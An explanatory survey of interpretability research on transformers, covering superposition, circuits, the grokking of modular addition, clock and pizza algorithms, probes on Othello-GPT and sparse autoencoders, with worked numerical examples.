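# Interpretable structures in trained network parameters and hidden states: how they are identified and whether they predict behaviour

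## What a network stores, and why its test score does not reveal its rule

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training starts these at random values and adjusts them in small steps, each meant to make the outputs on a batch of examples slightly less wrong. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the hidden state, or activation, changes from one input to the next. It consists of the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output.

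Ordinary testing counts how many of a network's outputs are right, without examining its parameters or hidden states. Interpretability researchers also examine these, looking for structure that a person can read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the most ambitious version of this work, mechanistic interpretability, to turning a compiled program back into source code. One reason to look inside is that two networks with the same test score can work quite differently, and may then give different outputs on inputs that nobody tested.

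### The parts of a transformer

The transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. For every token position, the network keeps a running total that starts with the embedding, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Each layer reads from this total, computes something and adds the result back. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

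Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one position to another. The head reads from each position j by computing a value vector, v_j = W_V x_j, where x_j is the residual stream at that position. For each destination position i, it then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and writes W_O r_i into the residual stream at position i.

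The weights A_ij form the attention pattern. The head computes them by comparing W_Q x_i with W_K x_j for every pair of positions, then applying the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The four W matrices are parameters and stay fixed across inputs, while x, v, r and A are hidden states and change with the input. W_Q and W_K determine which positions a head attends to, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them, so researchers can study attention and copying separately.

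The other kind, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the residual stream. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their 2021 analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness.

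After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training lowers the average loss, where the loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

A transformer with no layers is a single product of two matrices, the embedding and the unembedding. At best, it can learn how often one token follows another, so that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". A person could read its rule directly from its parameters, as a very large table. Each added layer makes the rule harder to read this way.

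### Features, superposition and circuits

The individual entries of the residual stream have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change the numbers but not the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and it often corresponds to a direction. In this picture the hidden state is a sum, h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + …, where w_1 is the direction of the first feature and f_1 is how strongly that feature is present. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it, but it does not follow from the architecture.

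A network can store more features in a space than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them with the help of a ReLU. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored additional features in directions that overlapped, since a two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles.

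*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand, with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If two features are active at full strength, each reads as only ½. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the hidden state is the same as if none were present. The scheme works because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

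When a network stores features in superposition, a failed search for them does not show that they are absent. Suppose a network stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, h = f_1 − f_2. Then h is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. If each is active one time in a hundred, independently of the other, a ReLU readout recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature, while the best linear readout recovers at most half. A researcher who tried only linear readouts might conclude that the network stored the features poorly.

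Superposition can also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. But Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are stored at right angles to each other, but turned 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features.

Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is the subset of parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can add 36 and 59 without writing out steps. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that approximates the size of the answer and another that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic cautioned that its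 method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Fuller accounts exist for much smaller networks, such as one trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face.

Researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by ablating it, which means deleting its contribution, or replacing it with an uninformative value, and seeing what changes. When Anthropic had the same model complete a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before the second line began. The researchers subtracted the "rabbit" component from the hidden state, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

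### Why a perfect score leaves the rule open

We cannot tell from the answer 95 alone whether the network used the two parallel paths, the school method or a memorised table. Suppose, for example, that a network learns to add one-digit numbers. There are 100 such sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The trainer picks 90 at random for training and keeps the other ten for the test.

The network might learn the ordinary procedure of adding digits and carrying, or it might learn a bare lookup table of the 90 training sums. Both give the same answers in training, but the table has no entries for the other ten sums, so it fails the test. A table that fills each gap by averaging the entries on either side would score 100% on the test, as the procedure does, provided every gap has stored neighbours. If 6 + 7 is missing, for example, it averages 5 + 7 = 12 and 7 + 7 = 14 and returns 13. For 46 + 7, the procedure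 returns 53, but the table has no nearby entries and might fall back on its closest one, 9 + 7, and return 16.

The ten test sums were new to the network, but the trainer drew them in the same way as the training sums, so they are in-distribution (ID). Sums with longer numbers differ systematically from the training sums and are out-of-distribution (OOD). A perfect ID score rules out the bare table but not the patched table, which gives the same answers as addition on every ID input. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about people in 1982. Any finite record of someone's sums that fits addition also fits a rule that matches addition up to some size and returns 5 for anything larger.

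Real networks have behaved much like the patched table. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they split the sums randomly into training and test sets, the model scored 100% on the test set. They then held out a square of 441 sums centred on 50 + 50 and trained on the rest, more than 95% of all the sums. The model did well near the edges of the square, where training examples were close by, but failed towards the middle. When they shrank the side of the square from 20 to 10, the failures disappeared.

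With the intermediate steps written out, the model still failed, but on different problems. It could now add 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that appeared in no training example.

Even if training favours simple rules, the simplest rule that fits the data may not be the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains why. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training set contains only two strings that qualify. Listing those two can take less space than stating the general rule, so a learner that favours short descriptions may learn the list instead. Favouring simplicity helps on more inputs of the same kind, but it can lead to the wrong rule for longer strings.

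Transformers can sometimes do more than interpolate between stored cases, though Hu and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on rows of binary cells in which each cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. The rule has eight possible inputs, and Gray withheld the answer for one. Changing any single bit flips the parity, so the inputs most similar to the withheld one all have the opposite answer, and prediction by similarity must get it wrong. Some of the networks still produced the correct answer. Ablating the second layer of these networks wiped out their accuracy.

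Success depended heavily on the run, with 8 of 80 runs working after 50 passes through the data and 47 of 60 after longer training on the entries that had failed at first. Gray's data also contained more information than the addition example, where the training sums do not determine what 46 + 7 should be. The networks had to predict several steps ahead, so a wrong guess for the missing entry causes errors in later cells that do count towards the loss. A separate solver confirmed that two steps are enough to determine the entry.

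So the architecture permits both outcomes, and the ID score does not show which one occurred. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that behaved almost identically on familiar inputs but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

### Three questions about structure inside a network

Examining a network's parameters and hidden states might reveal the rule that its test score does not, but only if three questions have good answers. How do researchers locate a structure among millions or billions of numbers? How do they tell whether the network learned that structure or whether it is an artefact of their method or data? And does a structure found on familiar inputs predict what the network will do on new ones?

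The second question matters because readable patterns are easy to find. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that some popular methods produce plausible interpretations of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random.

The third is hard because explanations are ambiguous in the same way as test scores. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron active for all of them could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model is biased if the neuron stands for "doctor", because it is then picking a gender from a profession, but not if the neuron stands for "male". Only inputs unlike the training data can show which interpretation is right.

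A structure can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) trained a version of the language model Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic and found that a linear classifier could read the last digit of a sum from its hidden state. Finding that digit answered the first question, but the model's accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, so the digit's presence did not predict how the model would add them. Li and colleagues found that certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones, but ablating some of the heads responsible made the network follow that rule more closely.

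## A fully worked case: the network that learned modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out from its parameters and hidden states how it computes its answers. Their explanation is among the most complete for any trained network, though later researchers have disputed parts of it.

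### A late jump in accuracy

The modulus was 113, so there were 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The network took three tokens as input (a, b and an equals sign) and produced 113 logits, one for each possible answer. It had one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on a random 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so parameters stay large only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinkage.

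The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking. Judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to memorise the training pairs for a long time and then suddenly learn the rule.

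### From the embedding to the logits

Nanda and colleagues began with the embedding, which holds 128 numbers for each of the 113 inputs. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas a table of random numbers would contain waves of all 56. Later parts of the network used five of the six, which the researchers call the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

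Each frequency k places the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The embedding stores that point's coordinates, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the starting point, the sum is automatically reduced modulo 113.

The network has only the coordinates of the two separate angles, and needs those of their sum. Two identities from school trigonometry supply them:

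cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute these approximately. The network then compares the result with every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, so the output matrices can store them as parameters. The logit for c is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the five key frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero.

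### The same calculation with modulus 7

Suppose that the modulus is 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The first two identities give (0.62, 0.78) for the sum, which is the point at 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. The third identity then gives a score for each candidate:

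| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both together | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest rivals, 0 and 2, score 0.62. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers in a different order, so the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5, which score low at frequency 1. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the best rival about 0.40. The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is 113, because with frequency 1 alone the nearest rival would score 0.998.

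### Checking the explanation

The parameters fit this account closely. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the matrices that lead from the neurons to the logits, and could rebuild the product almost exactly from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity. A formula with five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

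The researchers also ran ablations, because a close fit does not prove that the network relies on these waves. The loss rose substantially when they removed any one key frequency from the logits, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

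The account is less complete for individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, and less in the other 79. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and ask when the network had begun to use them. They defined two task-specific metrics for this:

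- **Restricted loss** is the loss that remains when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls once the circuit starts to produce right answers, even if memorised answers still dominate the full output.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. A memorised table should be spread over all the frequencies, so this deletion hardly affects it. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

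For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the circuit, although this could not be seen in its accuracy. Accuracy jumped only after the circuit had formed, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the parameters shrank sharply, the memorised part disappeared and test loss dropped.

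Weight decay probably drives the change, because the circuit gets the same training answers as the memorised table with smaller parameters. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and with enough training data the delay vanished. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a further test by Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They predicted two effects and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a smaller dataset, and in "semi-grokking" the late jump reaches only partial accuracy.

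These metrics work in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Computing restricted loss requires knowing the key frequencies first, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would happen.

Some of the structure may appear even earlier than restricted loss suggests. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined MLPs whose input weights form nearly square waves. Each wave has a position, called its phase, and a neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. This rule largely held even in networks trained on so many wrong labels that they never generalised. Idealised networks built from the phases of such models scored 95.8%, compared with 0.40% for the originals.

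The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. But the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, and the original networks gave wrong answers even though their phases were right. Readable structure in a network's parameters is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the architecture could lead to a different algorithm. Nanda's procedure, which they called the clock, has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Attention can do this because both the attention weights and the values they multiply depend on the input. They also trained transformers with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so can only add. These networks learned modular addition perfectly too.

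The constant-attention network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. With modulus 7, the pairs that sum to 1 include 0 and 1, 2 and 6, 3 and 5, and 4 and 4. Their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The lines cut the disc into slices, which is why the method is called "pizza". The midpoints of the first two pairs fall on one side of the centre and those of the last two on the other, so the network's output must not depend on which side a midpoint is on. This requires an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

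The pizza algorithm's logit is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. At frequency 1, this factor is 0.62 for 3 and 5. It falls to 0.22 for 3 and 6, which are almost opposite each other, and would be zero for exactly opposite points. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs which are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

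They proposed two metrics to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** measures whether a logit responds in the same way to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. The pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings first, so the responses should match. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the standard one 33.36%.
- **Distance irrelevance** measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the typical spread of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. The scores were 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

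Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to standard and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched only when the attention was closer to standard. Only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed circles by a strict criterion, and 12% or less of their deeper ones did. Some of the other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later detailed analysis.

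Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks are the same. They trained 703 networks of each architecture and grouped the neurons by frequency to examine them. They also examined one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the input to its MLP neurons, and the points formed the filled disc of the pizza account instead of the clock's circle. In the new networks, neither of the two older metrics always separated the architectures.

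This evidence is strong for the first layer of neurons but weaker for the network as a whole. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a large difference in gradient symmetricity between the two kinds of transformer. They also found a few neurons in the standard-attention networks that respond directly to a + b, as the clock account predicts, and they describe the attention in those networks as a weak form of nonlinearity. The two designs seem to share most of their geometry but differ in how much multiplication the attention layer does.

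McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a broader description that covers both. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. In the example with modulus 7, frequency 1 favoured 0, 1 and 2, while frequency 2 favoured 1, 4 and 5, and only 1 was in both groups.

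This also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for modulus 113 to give a 95% probability that the right answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of the right answer's score. Yet one-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding learn every available frequency, and the researchers do not know why adding an embedding or more layers reduces the number. Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail a description includes, a problem that also arises for explanations of other networks.

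### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is the simplest case of a more general task, in which a network is trained to name the combination of two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, known as S5. Order matters in S5, since swapping the first two objects and then reversing the last four gives a different result from reversing the last four and then swapping the first two.

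*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation account to this task. A representation assigns each operation g a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. Representations that cannot be split into smaller ones are called irreducible. On this account, the network embeds a and b as ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure reduces to Nanda's.

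Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment for S5 and for the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a coset, a block of related operations such as the 24 rearrangements in S5 that move one particular object to one particular place. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined operation belongs to its block. Otherwise the neuron can fire, and its output favours the answers outside the block.

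Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons combine to give an answer. They propose a third account that joins the two. In this account, five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions represent the five objects. Every operation in S5 corresponds to a matrix that moves these points onto one another, and each neuron's weights depend on a pair of the points. The weights come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They also take the same value for all the operations that move a given point to the same place, the pattern Stander and colleagues saw.

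To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 100 networks on S5. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, while their own account gave at least 95% for 45 of them. They could not build a useful bound from the representation account either, because it does not specify how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices. Their own account failed on about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these work differently from what it describes.

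A bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, because a true but incomplete explanation can also give that bound. Stander and colleagues supported the account by intervening on their networks. But when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, the results also favoured the coset account, so the interventions were weak evidence for it.

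The new account also explains why networks learn one of S5's two four-dimensional irreducible representations much more often than the other, a difference that had puzzled researchers. The common one needs a set of only five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

The disagreement is not fully resolved. McCracken and colleagues (2025) treat the coset results as refuting the representation account, and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets.

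### Theories of how training finds the structure

Most of this work studies networks after training, but theorists have since tried to explain why training produces such networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which all grow during training. The frequency that starts out larger and with its input and output phases better aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron, so the random starting values determine which frequency each neuron will use.

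Their analysis also shows how imprecise neurons combine to give a precise answer. A single neuron produces the useful wave cos(w(a+b−c)) along with unwanted terms that depend on its phase. When the phases are spread evenly around the circle, most of the unwanted terms cancel. If the neurons square their inputs and cover all the frequencies equally, the logit for a candidate c is proportional to −1, plus p/2 if c is the right answer, plus p/4 if c equals 2a, plus p/4 if c equals 2b (all modulo p). For 3 + 5 with modulus 7, the right answer gets 2.5, the two false peaks at 6 and 3 get 0.75, and every other candidate gets −1.

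He et al. found that only the even part of the activation function matters, meaning the part that gives the same output for x and −x. They replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², which are even, but fell to about 4% (chance level for their modulus of 23) with x or x³, which have no even part. Here, understanding the mechanism lets us predict how the network behaves after a change that was not part of its training.

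They agree with Nanda that, during grokking, weight decay removes what the circuit does not need. But in their runs the parameters were still growing when test loss began to fall sharply, whereas in Nanda's they were shrinking. Their runs also used a different architecture, stronger weight decay and 75% of the pairs for training.

The most general result, proved by Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *Sequential Group Composition*, covers every finite group. Two-layer networks with very small starting parameters learn the task one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each representation is present in the vectors that encode the inputs. This supports Chughtai and colleagues' view that representations are the natural units of the solution.

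Marchetti and colleagues also considered sequences of k operations. The number of neurons a two-layer network needs grows exponentially with k. A recurrent network can instead combine the operations one after another in k steps, and a deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs in about log k layers. The proof for two-layer networks assumes that the neurons are polynomial instead of ReLU and that the network is trained on every possible sequence, so it does not address grokking, which requires held-out data.

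These theories analyse training in terms of waves or representations from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training does not have to find waves just because a network can solve the task with them. It tries to derive the choice of frequencies from the training data, using the largest terms in the gradient.

### Why this case is easier than language

Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 inputs, and they knew the right answer to each. The network solved its one task with a single circuit, and mathematicians had long understood the waves it used. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their two metrics apply only to small networks on this one problem.

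Prediction was also easier in this test because the held-out pairs were in-distribution, a random sample of the same 12,769 pairs made of the same 113 numbers. The network has no embedding for any other number, so no one can check how its circuit would handle one. Language models, however, receive inputs unlike their training data. Marchetti and colleagues note that several teams have found similar waves in large language models doing arithmetic. But those models also handle numbers of any length, in sentences that nobody could list in advance.

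## Reading structure from hidden states

With larger models, researchers have to work from a sample of inputs. They run the model on these inputs, record its hidden states and look for patterns, without changing anything inside the model.

### Linear probes and the Othello board

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts one property from the hidden state. The researcher records the hidden state x at some layer for many inputs and labels each state with the property's true value y. The probe computes p = softmax(Wx + b), which gives a probability for each possible value. Training adjusts W and b to lower the average of −log p_y and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new inputs shows how well weighted sums of the hidden state's entries can separate the values. If the property is a number, researchers use linear regression and report R², the share of the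 property's variation that the probe predicts.

Much of the debate about probes has centred on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. Working out the board position from a list of moves therefore requires tracking every flip.

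Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as C4, and predicted the next one. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% after they excluded all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves, leaving the other three, and retrained the model.

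Li and his co-authors then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. A flexible probe can sometimes learn a task by itself. Researchers check for this with control tasks, but here the untrained network served as the comparison. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly.

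Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. To see why the labels matter, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white) is the product m·s, and no weighted sum of m and s can reproduce that product. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

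Later work has mostly supported the claim that models represent the Othello board linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation even in a one-layer model, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reported further evidence from seven model families, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5.

High scores can also mislead, because much of the board is easy to guess from the moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on a description that recorded who had placed each disc but left out any flips. These classifiers reached 80% accuracy on the colour labels, compared with 74% for the linear probe, so the probe's accuracy was not evidence that the network had computed any flips. On the "mine" and "yours" labels, classifiers given the same description reached 81%, while the linear probe reached 99%.

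Garg calls the score available from such simple information the floor, and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The probe's score can then be rescaled as

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board state. The "mine" and "yours" probe scores more than nine-tenths of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

The ceiling matters most when the inputs change. Garg also trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and tested them on data where each study was noisier. The R² for one quantity that the network had to infer fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about that quantity, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the fall in R² was not a sign that the network's representation had broken down.

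None of these scores shows whether the network uses the board to choose moves, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's directions to the residual stream, for example to turn one disc from "yours" into "mine". They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it, so the network does use the board.

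The board representation accounts for only part of how the network finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves before the layer where the probe could first read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves.

A probe also doesn't show how the network gets from the board to a move. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted short decision trees to the neurons and found that 913 of the 2,048 in layer 5 behaved much like if-then rules. For example, a neuron might detect that a particular diagonal makes a particular square legal. Deleting the neurons that matched one pattern lowered the probability of the move nearly twice as much when that pattern made it legal as when a different pattern did.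 Much of this network seems to consist of separate rules for separate patterns, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it to every square.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for features without labels, by learning to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions. An encoder turns the hidden state x into a long list of numbers z, called latents, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

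z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching latent measures how strongly that direction is present. The function f sets most of the latents to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises latent activity, and λ sets the balance between them. There are many more directions than dimensions, so without some limit on activity the SAE could rebuild x in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Some newer designs drop the second term and instead keep only the k largest latents.

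Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance and its L0. Explained variance is 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², where E is an average over inputs and x̄ is the average hidden state. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than x̄. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Allowing more active latents generally improves the reconstruction but leaves more of them to interpret for each token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B and varied L0 between 80 and 320.

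An SAE can reconstruct hidden states well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as features in real models seem to be. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found the common directions, which contribute most to the reconstruction, and missed nearly all the rare ones.

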